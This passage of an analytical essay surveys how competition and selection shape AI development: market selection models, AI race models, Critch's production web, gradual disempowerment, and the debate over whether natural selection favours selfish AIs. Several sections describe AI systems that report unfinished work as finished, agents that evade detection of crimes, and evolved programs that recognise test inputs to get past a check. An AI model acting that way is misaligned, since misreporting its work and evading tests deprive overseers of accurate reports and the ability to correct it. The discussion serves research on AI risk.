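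Waiting also hides what an agent values. While the contest lasts, a patient altruist, a paperclip-maker and a locust might all do nearly the same things. A developer who inferred their values from their behaviour would conclude that all three wanted growth, and would be wrong about the altruist.

In space, the outcome would depend partly on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. If a settled galaxy is easy to defend, slower colonists can keep what they have. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk gave defenders about an 80 percent chance of having the advantage, and so estimated that leaving locusts unopposed would lose roughly 20 percent of the future's expected value. Carlsmith finds such confidence surprising. The estimate is also incomplete because good defences protect only galaxies that somebody already holds. Locusts could still reach unclaimed galaxies first, unless everyone's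 ships travel so close to the speed of light that burning extra fuel barely makes them faster.

The same commenter mentions a danger that defences might not stop. If it is possible to trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state, an agent with very few resources could destroy everything, and good agents would gain nothing by copying that strategy.

### Competition that rewards cooperation

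In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), the text of a talk, AI researcher Beren Millidge disputes the idea that intense competition removes everything people value. He points out that Malthusian competition produced humans. It also produced an enormous variety of plankton, although the ocean offers them few obvious niches. One explanation is frequency-dependent selection, in which a species loses some of its advantage as it becomes very common, because its rivals and predators gain more by specialising against it.

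Millidge similarly argues that competition produced many of the human values people now hope to protect from it. A group whose members help each other is stronger than the same number of people fighting separately, so competition can favour affection and loyalty. Anger makes people punish cheats, which keeps the group together. Rules such as "do not steal" save people from working out each time whether they would get away with stealing.

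Millidge says this happens only under certain conditions. The agents need roughly equal power, so that a coalition can restrain any one of them. They need opportunities for mutual gain, ways to communicate and to prevent cheating, and memories of how others behaved, because somebody who will never meet you again has little reason to keep a promise. They also need limited computing power, because an agent that could always work out the best moment to betray its partners would have no use for a general rule against betrayal. Millidge acknowledges that AI systems might not meet several of these conditions. They could merge with each other instead of trading, or read each other's minds so well that cheating became impossible, and then many of the values that exist to prevent cheating might disappear.

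The condition of equal power is the weakest part of the case for optimism. Humans cooperate with each other far more than they do with chickens, which have nothing to bargain with. Carlsmith similarly replies that cooperation benefits the strong when they deal with each other, but gives nobody a reason to be kind to the weak. AI systems might therefore develop honesty and friendship among themselves without extending either to people.

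Competition might still protect the weak indirectly. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, Liam Patell of the research organisation GovAI used evolutionary game theory to argue that competition between states can settle into a pattern that preserves citizens' welfare. The result holds under certain conditions, such as when there are only two states.

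Carlsmith leaves open the possibility that even a world of locusts would have some value. Locusts would have to be intelligent to build spaceships and outwit each other, and if every mind that can model itself is conscious, their world would contain a lot of consciousness. He is more doubtful that it would contain pleasure or beauty. He suggests we might feel about such a world as we do about wild nature, which some people admire and others find horrifying.

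### The dangers of preventing competition

If good agents can't copy the winning strategy and can't bargain with those who use it, somebody could still prevent the competition. Carlsmith considers bans on creating agents with locust-like values, and limits on reproduction, space colonisation, military power and technical progress. He finds all these measures frightening and compares them to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

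The authority would need great foresight. It would have to control competition among its own departments as well as among its subjects, without preventing people's opinions from changing. Carlsmith warns that people who favour such an authority tend to imagine the best version of it, but they might get one that is totalitarian or merely incompetent, like a guild that keeps out anyone who does the job better.

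Someone in the audience proposed banning only locusts. That would require much less power, and Carlsmith agreed that it would help if the other handicaps are minor. But a locust and a patient altruist would act alike until the competition ends, so an inspector who looked only at behaviour would have to ban both or allow both. Enforcing the ban therefore depends on being able to inspect an agent's values directly.

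Carlsmith still concludes that the best futures probably require constraining competition a good deal, at least when it involves locusts. His answer is the right mixture of control from above and freedom from below. He calls this a bit boring, and it is also incomplete because he has no formula for the mixture.

### What markets select for

Another questioner asked Carlsmith why he expected competition to erode goodness when markets reward firms for giving people what they want. He replied that markets weight people's wants by how much money they have. A staple-maker and a paperclip-maker could trade efficiently forever in a world with no conscious beings. The outcome therefore depends on who ends up with the money, which economists have studied in detail.

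The debate among economists began with firms. Critics had objected that real managers lack the information to maximise profits. Armen Alchian answered in 1950 that a firm's reasoning doesn't matter, because firms that make losses disappear regardless. Three years later, Milton Friedman argued that this natural selection helps to justify treating businesses as profit-maximisers. The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley recount this history in an encyclopedia entry, *Market Competition and Selection* (2007), and note that Alchian had claimed less than Friedman. Selection operates only among firms that exist, so the survivors may not be maximising profits. Alchian compared it to a race, in which "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf."

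Firms that maximise profits may not even survive. Blume and Easley describe a model by Dutta and Radner in which a firm that maximises the expected value of its dividends pays out everything above a certain reserve. A run of losses eventually exhausts that reserve. Firms that keep more money have a chance of lasting forever, so after enough time nearly all the survivors could be firms that never maximised profits.

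The theory gives a more exact answer for investors. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, found that if traders are equally patient and some have correct expectations, only those with correct expectations survive. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this to every Pareto optimal allocation, meaning one where nobody could gain without somebody else losing. They showed that survival in such an economy depends entirely on patience and beliefs.

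Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, give a simple version. In each period one of several states of the world occurs, and state $s$ has a fixed true probability $\rho_s$. Trader $i$ believes that the probability is $\rho^i_s$, and has a discount factor $\beta_i$ between 0 and 1, which is the weight she gives to the next period relative to the present one. Her survival index is

$$s_i = \log \beta_i - \sum_s \rho_s \log \frac{\rho_s}{\rho^i_s}.$$

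The sum measures how wrong her beliefs are, and it is zero if they are exactly right. Her consumption eventually falls towards zero if any other trader has a higher index.

The result depends on strong assumptions. Traders live forever, never revise their beliefs, and assign some probability to every possible outcome. The total supply of goods stays between fixed limits. As a trader's consumption approaches zero, the value it places on a little more grows without limit. Markets are complete, so traders can bet on every possible outcome. Nobody can steal, fight, or persuade anyone else to adopt new values.

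The index does not include what traders want goods for, so a miser has no survival advantage over a philanthropist who is equally patient and accurate. Within its assumptions, the model therefore supports strategy-stealing for every difference in values except patience.

That exception can be large. Suppose two traders have the same beliefs and logarithmic utility, so that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. The patient trader has a discount factor of 0.99 and the impatient one 0.96. Writing $c^P_t$ and $c^I_t$ for what they consume in period $t$, the conditions for an optimal allocation give

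$$\frac{c^P_t}{c^I_t} = \frac{c^P_0}{c^I_0}\left(\frac{0.99}{0.96}\right)^t.$$

After 100 periods the ratio has changed by a factor of about 22.

With logarithmic utility, a trader spends a fraction $1-\beta$ of her wealth in each period. If the two start with equal wealth, the impatient trader at first consumes four times as much as the patient one. Their consumption is equal after about 45 periods. By period 100, the patient trader consumes more than five times as much and owns about 96 percent of the wealth. Neither has cheated the other, and no bargain would have made them both better off. This is a mild form of Carlsmith's harder problem, because a value loses influence even though nobody has wasted anything.

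A developer who weighted people's preferences by their wealth would now give the patient trader's preferences 96 percent of the weight, up from 50 percent at the start. All we can infer about her values from her wealth is that she was willing to wait. Yet her other preferences, such as those about religion or the treatment of animals, would gain the same weight, though they played no part in her success. Giving more weight to patience is easier to defend, since people arguably endorse it on reflection, and many spendthrifts would agree.

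Her wealth doesn't guarantee good judgement either. Suppose the traders bet on a fair coin and the patient one thinks it lands heads 60 percent of the time. Her index is about −0.030, while the impatient trader, who is right about the coin, has an index of −0.041. The patient trader still ends up with nearly everything, as she would with any belief up to about 62 percent. If the total supply of goods is constant, market odds on heads also approach 60 percent, so an observer who trusted the market would adopt her mistaken belief.

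When markets are incomplete, as real ones are, this limited connection between success and accuracy can fail. Blume and Easley describe traders who are too optimistic about an asset and bid up its price. Better-informed traders sensibly decide that saving is a bad deal at that price, so they consume more today. The optimists save more and eventually own the economy. What traders want from consumption can also affect who survives in such markets, so the miser and the philanthropist may no longer be equally likely to survive.

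In all of these models, wealth moves between people whose values stay the same. In a later survey, *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, Blume and Easley (2008) explain that they left out social learning partly because economists did not yet have much to say about how it interacts with market selection. An impatient trader who watched her neighbour grow rich might learn to save. She would then keep more of her wealth, but she would have given up one of her values. She might see this as growing wiser or as giving in to pressure, and her wealth would be the same either way.

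## Models of races and of economies run by competing AI

The impatient trader got the outcome she chose, consuming early and being poor later. By contrast, in a *race to the bottom*, the kind of competition that Alexander called Moloch, every party gives up something it values, such as safety, and none gets ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of such a race, in which teams compete to build the first powerful AI.

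### A race between two teams

Each team has a capability $c$ for building AI and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$ and otherwise works.

A disaster is worth 0 to every team, and a team's own success is worth 1. A rival's success is worth $1 - e$, where $e$ is the enmity between the teams. At $e = 0$ a team doesn't mind who wins, and at $e = 1$ it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

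Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below $s - \Delta$. Winning that way is worth about $s - \Delta$ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth $s(1-e)$. The follower therefore prefers to overtake whenever

$$s - \Delta > s(1-e), \quad \text{that is, whenever} \quad s > \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

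So the leader takes precautions up to $\Delta/e$ and no further, or complete precautions if $\Delta/e$ is 1 or more.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and accepts a 40 percent chance of disaster. Its expected payoff is 0.6 and the follower's is 0.3. If both teams had taken complete precautions, the leader would still have won, and the payoffs would have been 1 and 0.5. Both teams would prefer that outcome, but the leader can't achieve it alone, because the follower has cut its safety to 0.3 and would win if the leader were any more careful.

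If enmity is 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70 percent. A treaty is harder to arrange in this case, since the follower gets nothing whether the leader succeeds or causes a disaster. This is close to Carlsmith's harder problem, in which the losing side has no reason to sign. If enmity is 0.3 or less, the leader can take complete precautions without a treaty.

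### More teams and more information

To find the average risk, Armstrong and his co-authors draw each team's capability at random between 0 and $\mu$, with every value equally likely. A large $\mu$ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. They then compare teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. For $\mu = 2$ and an enmity of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

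| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

The effect of extra teams is easiest to see when the teams have no information. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of a rival is worth $se$. With $n$ teams, the team would have won anyway with probability $1/n$, and in those cases the cut adds $\varepsilon$ to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at $s = \mu/(en)$. With more teams, each is less likely to win anyway, so it loses less by cutting safety.

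Information makes the race more dangerous because some teams learn from it that they must take risks to win. A team that knows it is weak will cut its precautions, since it has little hope of winning otherwise. When everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts precautions if the follower is close behind.

Both results have exceptions. If two teams have an enmity of 0.5 and $\mu$ is also 0.5, the risk is 78 percent when each team knows only its own capability and 67 percent when every team's capability is public, though it is lowest, at 50 percent, when no team knows any. And if each team knows only its own capability and $\mu$ is 6, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from about 2 percent to 0.5 percent, because only weak teams take risks in that case and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

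### Where regulation helps and where it harms

Developers may not calculate an equilibrium. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a population of developers who copy strategies that have worked well for others. Some always develop safely, some never do, and others start safely and then repeat whatever their rival did in the previous round. Safe development costs money and moves at speed 1. Unsafe development costs nothing extra and moves at a higher speed $s$ (a different $s$ from the safety level above), but a developer who always uses it has a probability $p_r$ of a setback that wipes out its gains.

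If the prize is large and near, the smaller profits along the way hardly matter. Count payoffs per round, with the prize per round set to 1, and suppose unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast and has a 60 percent chance of a setback. Each developer then expects roughly the following:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Develop safely | 0.50 | 0 |
| Develop unsafely | 0.60 | 0.30 |

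A developer does better by being unsafe whatever its rival does, but two unsafe developers do worse than two safe ones. When developers copy whoever is most successful, unsafe development therefore spreads and leaves everyone worse off.

More generally, two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones when $p_r > 1 - 1/s$. Safety spreads by imitation only when the risk is higher still, with $p_r > 1 - 1/(3s)$. The 3 appears because an unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe rival and half of it from an unsafe one, which adds up to three times what a safe developer gets, half from a safe rival and nothing from an unsafe one.

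At a speed of 1.5, the two boundaries are 0.33 and 0.78. Han and his co-authors call the range between them the dilemma zone, where rules that enforce safety help. Above 0.78, safety spreads without such rules. Below 0.33, enforcing safety makes developers poorer, because the extra speed is worth the risk to them. When more than two teams race, the dilemma zone grows and the zone where safety spreads by itself disappears.

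In a very long race, profits along the way matter more than the final prize, and safe strategies spread more easily. They can spread even when taking risks would benefit everyone more, so Han and colleagues recommend encouraging risk-taking in those cases.

I would put less weight on that advice than on the boundaries. -->

Welfare in this model is the average payoff of the developers and excludes everyone outside the race. Han and his co-authors also considered setbacks that harm the other racers, and the boundaries for short races stayed the same. If a setback harmed the public as well, rules that enforce safety could be worthwhile at much lower risk.

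### Races in which rivals can respond

Armstrong's teams choose once and can't react to each other. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms keep developing their technology until each decides to stop for good. The risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits depends on how advanced the leading technology is. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a definite limit, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. If the firms learn of each other's decisions too slowly, both may keep developing until disaster is certain.

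Information therefore makes this race safer, the reverse of Armstrong's result. The two results are compatible because Armstrong's teams learn about capabilities before making a single choice, while these firms learn about conduct and can still respond to it. Trust also matters, because every equilibrium ends in disaster if each firm thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop. At intermediate levels of trust, faster monitoring can at first make things worse by tempting each firm to wait for the other to stop.

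The same economists let firms slow down and speed up again in a later model. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, safety knowledge advances at a steady speed $g$, where a firm's top speed is 1, and disaster is possible only while the most advanced AI is ahead of that knowledge. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate $\alpha$, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate $\beta$. The outcome depends on the effective hazard $\lambda$, which summarises how dangerous it is to race:

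- If $\lambda < (1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing, in which both firms keep level with safety knowledge, is not.
- If $\lambda$ lies between $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ and $(1-g)\alpha$, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If $\lambda > (1-g)\alpha$, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

In one of their examples, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1, the hazard is 0.9, and both firms would rather pace. But against a rival that never slows down, a leader with a small head start earns 0.345 per unit of its initial profit by racing at once, and 0.340 by pacing until the rival catches up. With the same preferences, the two firms could also pace forever if each expected the other to. At low hazards, both firms profit more from racing, so they want to race, whatever the public thinks. Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain at intermediate hazards, because a firm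 with a hidden internal model can build a lead before its rival notices.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much a race might raise the risk of catastrophe. In the model, three competing labs pass through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, they take 69 months and the chance is about 4 percent. These figures are an illustration rather than a forecast, since Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and sets the strength of competition so that the labs choose that speed.

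The comparisons between policies are more informative. If one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow only partway. If every lab must spend a quarter of its computing power on safety but may still race, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent. If every lab publishes its findings immediately, no lab can get ahead, and all of them slow to the coordinated pace. Gan admits that real open-source releases are late and incomplete.

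Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that above a critical market size, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) even though achieving it has negative expected value for them. They also find that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed, which agrees with Armstrong's main result about the number of teams.

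### The production web

In all these races, somebody knowingly takes a risk. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes a future in which humanity dies out without any one person or machine causing it. "Multipolar" means having several independent powers, none of which can set rules for all.

Critch's story begins with software that helps managers run companies. It works so well that it replaces the managers and later most other workers, who receive generous retirement packages. Companies that don't adopt it fall behind. Automated construction, manufacturing and utility companies trade more and more with each other, until they need nothing from anyone else. Critch calls this network the production web. It sells people cheap goods, so nobody can easily prove harm in court, and countries with strict regulations lose business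 to countries without them. By the time people realise that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the web too much to shut it down. The companies gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need.

Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks automating instead of being bypassed, and it ends the same way each time. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends towards the same result whichever agents carry out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant, where different people may lead at different times and anyone who wanders off catches up. In the production web, competition removes slower producers, so reforming one company would mostly let another take its place. This is selection among firms, and it doesn't require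 any firm to want a world without people.

The weakest part of the story is its explanation of why the companies' owners lose out. As the strategy-stealing assumption suggests, an AI chief executive that did what its shareholders wanted could pass the proceeds to them and still produce as much as its rivals. If it let them starve instead, that AI would seem to be at fault, and the story would be about ordinary misalignment rather than competition.

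Critch answers that alignment comes in degrees. At first, a board might meet regularly with its AI executive to correct it. The meetings slow the company down, so the board gives them up, though it wishes other boards would keep theirs. This explains how people could gradually lose control. But a few large governments could require the meetings, and they already regulate companies over much smaller dangers. An honest AI adviser would also warn them. The story therefore works only if nobody notices the drift or governments can't agree with each other.

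### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give reasons why governments might fail too. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. AI that replaces people would weaken both this control and this dependence.

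In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of the economy. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI did the work, wages would shrink and companies would sell more to other automated companies. Total output might still grow quickly, so there would be little warning in the usual statistics. People might stay rich while losing influence, or automated companies might outbid them for land and energy until people could no longer afford necessities.

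Kulveit and his co-authors argue that states' need for citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials encouraged governments to provide schools and political rights. Countries that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Taxes on AI companies could put every government in that position, and automated police would not refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Oil doesn't always have this effect, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one. But Norway still needs its citizens to work and to staff its government, so it doesn't show what would happen in a state that needed them for neither.

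Culture has depended on people in a different way, because an idea that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. This limited how harmful a lasting idea could be. AI systems that write, select and pass on ideas could remove that limit. Kulveit and his co-authors give the early example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users shared its conversations online, where they became training data for later models, and a few lines of prompting can now produce a similar character in another company's model. The example is mild, since people spread Sydney because it entertained them, and companies now usually modify their models to suppress it.

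One objection is that these institutions can correct one another. For instance, a state could tax AI companies and pay its citizens an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that citizens would then depend on the state just when it had stopped depending on them. Influence between institutions can also make matters worse, as when tobacco companies used their wealth to shape laws and public attitudes.

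*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. The criticism seems fair, because AI development needs electricity, chips, customers and political permission, and a society whose incomes and institutions were failing might stop providing them. Such an interruption would protect people only if it came before AI could supply these things itself.

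Kulveit and his co-authors identify pressures in one direction, but they don't calculate how much representation a state would withdraw for each job it automated. Their argument is therefore a weaker guide than a model to how large the effects would be.

### What a competitor's choices reveal

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he answered, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well. Fudenberg and Koh use the exchange to introduce their model. The speed at which the two companies were developing AI isn't enough to show that their leaders cared little about slowing down, though such statements are easy to make and don't prove that they did care.

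The two-team race shows that a team's conduct can mislead observers about what it values. Armstrong and his co-authors give both teams the same enmity, but only the follower's enmity enters the calculation of the leader's safety level. Suppose the leader doesn't care who wins, while the follower still has an enmity of 0.5. The leader is 0.3 ahead, as before, and still chooses a safety level of 0.6. If it were more careful, it would lose to a follower with a 70 percent chance of causing a disaster. An observer might mistake the leader's 40 percent risk for ambition, but the leader accepted it only to prevent the larger risk.

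People seem to behave similarly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers who repeatedly chose between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half steps. Unsafe moves paid more right away but increased the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

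A separate test of each volunteer's attitude to risk did not predict who would play unsafely. The best predictor was whether the rival had just played unsafely. Volunteers who were behind also tended to take more risks, though this was statistically significant in only some of the analyses. The researchers had not planned either analysis in advance, and volunteers playing for small sums may not resemble the heads of AI companies. Still, a developer who tried to infer these volunteers' attitudes to risk from their moves would probably have learned more about how their opponents had played.

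Choices under competition can still be informative to someone who knows the rules of the race. In the two-team model, an observer who knew the size of the lead could work out the follower's enmity from the leader's safety level. The observer would need to know the lead because a bitter rivalry with a large lead can produce the same safety level as a milder one with a small lead.

The gap between what competitors choose and what they want also depends on three assumptions: that precautions slow competitors down, that the winner gains much more than the others, and that they can't make and enforce an agreement. The gap closes in Armstrong's model if skill matters enough, and in Gan's if all labs share their findings immediately. In Fudenberg and Koh's, it can close just because each firm expects the other to slow down. For gradual disempowerment, the crucial assumptions are that AI can replace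 people in nearly every role and that people can't keep control of AI through ownership or law. Where these conditions hold, a company's conduct is better evidence of its values after its rivals have agreed to stop than while they are racing.

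## Does natural selection apply to AI systems?

In the race models, the competitors are the companies and teams that build AI. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that selection also acts on the AI systems themselves, and that the systems most likely to spread will gain influence at people's expense. If so, the traits of a widely used AI system would be poor evidence of what its developers intended.

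### Hendrycks's argument

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, even if some developers build unselfish ones.

To support the first premise, he argues that AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. AI systems vary, because companies and armies adapt them to different jobs. Later systems resemble earlier ones, because developers modify old models or have new ones imitate them. Even a model trained from scratch reuses architectures and datasets that worked before. And people copy some systems more than others.

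Hendrycks thinks these conditions matter because competition will keep developers from giving AI whatever character they like. Suppose most companies tell their AI agents not to break the law, but a less scrupulous company tells its agent not to get caught. That agent can do everything the others can, and can also commit profitable crimes that nobody detects. It will tend to earn more, so rivals will copy it. Armies are under similar pressure from rival states. People check AI agents' work carefully at first, then less often as months pass without a mistake, and eventually let them control bank accounts and hire staff. Once AI systems design their own successors, people have little say in what the next generation is like.

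Hendrycks thinks competition has already made AI less safe. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, plays better, but its reasoning is much harder to follow. Language models have developed abilities that their makers neither intended nor foresaw. In these cases, developers gave up transparency for performance. This is weaker evidence that selection favours selfishness, because the newer systems spread by performing better, and their opacity was a side effect.

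He does expect some traits that people want, such as accuracy, to spread. But a product can also spread because it merely appears useful or because it is hard to switch off. A company is more likely to deactivate an AI system that is easy to remove than one built into its daily operations.

### Selfishness without motives

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps an organism or program spread its own information, often at the expense of others. For example, the lancet liver fluke is a parasite that makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat them both. The fluke doesn't plan to exploit anyone, and an AI system that takes over a person's job can likewise be selfish in this sense without feelings or motives. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, calls a trait selfish if it expands AIs' influence at humans' expense. Such traits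 include helping people build AI that is more intelligent but harder to interpret.

This definition is so broad that the conclusion becomes easier to reach and less alarming. A spreadsheet that replaced bookkeepers would arguably qualify. To establish that selection favours deceiving overseers or resisting shutdown, Hendrycks needs to show that those particular traits help a system spread even though people will try to remove them.

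### The reply from domestication

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding meets them too. Puppies differ in temperament and partly inherit it, and breeders decide which dogs have offspring. Yet most breeds are gentle, because people kill dogs that attack them or prevent those dogs from breeding. They argue that selfishness usually comes from blind selection, in which nobody chooses which individuals reproduce. In their view, Hendrycks shows that AI undergoes selection in the broad sense, then draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection.

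They take from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith the idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions:

- Fidelity of copying. Copies have to be accurate enough to preserve useful traits but not so perfect that nothing new appears.
- Reproductive specialisation. In animals, only egg and sperm cells pass on genes, while slime moulds have no such clear division.
- Smoothness of the fitness landscape. In a smooth landscape, a small change in design makes a small change in success.
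- Dependence on intrinsic features. Members can succeed because of their own traits or because of luck.

Boudry and Friederich also consider how far traits spread between lineages and, most importantly, how far intelligent agents direct the process. AI companies constantly borrow from each other, and engineers often make large redesigns instead of small changes. In the Price equation, a redesign belongs to the transmission term, which can be much larger than the selection term.

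Borrowing may not weaken selection as much as they suggest. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) studied models that inherit from several parents. When a new model learned from the average of its parents' outputs, the benefit of having several parents disappeared. But when each parent contributed what it did best, merged language models outperformed all their parents. Companies that borrow selectively could therefore combine useful traits from different lineages, as sexual reproduction does.

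Competition between breeders is another possible problem for the domestication reply. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation, which became safer in a competitive market because passengers cared about safety and regulators enforced it. In the essay *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) adds that companies hurry to retrain chatbots that behave dangerously, and that even hostile states don't want weapons that turn on their owners. These are good reasons to doubt that competition always rewards dangerous designs. But AI failures can be harder to notice than plane crashes. A customer may never learn that an AI agent reported an unfinished job as finished.

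Domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe, either. People have bred some dogs to be vicious, and an army could do the same with AI. Boudry and Friederich define domestication by who controls reproduction. By that standard, AI models are more domesticated than house cats, because people still decide which models to develop and release, while most cats choose their own mates.

The two philosophers concede that Hendrycks's conclusion could hold if AI systems had "gone feral", meaning that they copied themselves without human supervision and competed for computing power. Even then, intelligent systems might direct their own evolution, so losing human control wouldn't necessarily mean blind selection. That would do little to reassure people whose values differed from the ones guiding the AI's choices.

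### Cowen's request for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen had made a similar objection in April 2023, in the Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*. Cowen said Hendrycks put the chance of doom above 80 percent, and he wanted to see an explicit model before accepting that figure. He argued that people will copy the AIs that please them, at least in the early stages, and that most people don't try to hire ruthless assistants. He added that people could use principal-agent contracts, which reward a worker for good results, and stop investing in AI that shirks.

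Hendrycks does count usefulness as a trait that spreads, but he doesn't calculate when it would outweigh the harmful traits. Harris's model, in which humans allocate the computing power, is one later attempt at such a calculation. Even a much simpler one shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a share $p$ of AI systems have a habit of reporting unfinished work as finished. Users like the reports and copy these systems $1+a$ times as often as the others. Developers then remove the habit from a fraction $r$ of the new copies that have it. The next share is

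$$p' = \frac{p(1+a)(1-r)}{1+ap}.$$

While the habit is rare, it spreads only if $r < a/(1+a)$, where $a$ is its copying advantage and $r$ is the share of cases developers correct each generation. With a copying advantage of 10 percent, developers can stop it by correcting a little over 9 percent of cases per generation. If they detect none, it grows from 1 percent of systems to about half in 48 generations. Users spread the habit and developers remove it, so both processes in this model depend on human choice. Domestication works here if developers can see the fault and competition doesn't discourage them from fixing it.

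### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on "evolvable AI" in the journal *PNAS*. They distinguish two scenarios in the abstract, which The Living Library reprints. In a *breeder* scenario, humans set the fitness criteria and control reproduction. In an *ecosystem* scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes.

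This distinction settles part of the dispute. Boudry and Friederich are right that breeding needn't produce selfishness, and Hendrycks has a much stronger case about ecosystems. Boudry accepts the distinction in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), writing that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. He thinks evolution is a better reason to worry about selfish AI than the more common argument that any sufficiently intelligent system will seek power, because evolution is known to produce selfish creatures. But he also thinks AI is less like an ecosystem than the *PNAS* paper suggests.

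### Programs that evolved in a computer

Müller and his co-authors draw on digital evolution, including Tierra, for evidence about ecosystems, according to The Brighter Side's *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*. The ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra around 1990. He started it with one 80-instruction program that could only copy itself. Copying errors produced variants, which competed for memory and processor time.

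Parasites of 45 instructions soon appeared, which had lost the code for copying and used their neighbours' code instead. Some hosts evolved resistance. Then hyperparasites evolved, which took over the parasites' processor time and used it to copy themselves. Later hyperparasites depended on cooperating with each other, and cheats evolved to exploit them.

Ray avoided choosing which programs survived in Tierra, because programs under artificial selection "are not free to invent their own fitness functions". None of his programs could plan or understand what it was doing, so Tierra supports the claim that selfish behaviour can arise without motives. It is weaker evidence about commercial AI, since Ray let the programs run each other's code and gave them no useful work to do.

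Avida, a later system, allows something closer to breeding. Each program normally has its own protected memory, and experimenters can give extra processor time to programs that solve set problems. But breeding can fail there too. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop his programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant separately and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds held steady for a while and then began to rise again. The programs had evolved to recognise the test inputs and stop copying themselves when they received those inputs.

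Ofria's programs also weaken one of Boudry and Friederich's replies. Boudry and Friederich consider the objection that an intelligent AI might pretend to be docile while developers were choosing, and answer that the argument is circular because only an already selfish AI would do this. But Ofria's programs had no earlier wish to survive, and needed only mutations that changed their behaviour during his test to get past it. Boudry and Friederich make a stronger point when they say that Darwinian selection could be responsible for deception only if the deception built up over many generations without developers managing to reverse it. Ofria's programs went through far more generations than commercial models have.

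Controlling reproduction seems to restrict how programs evolve. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026) compares programs that had to evolve their own way of copying with programs that the system copied automatically. With automatic copying, the solutions to each task came from a much narrower range of ancestors. A breeder may therefore face fewer surprises, but Ofria's experience shows that some can still occur.

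### Can breeders stay in control?

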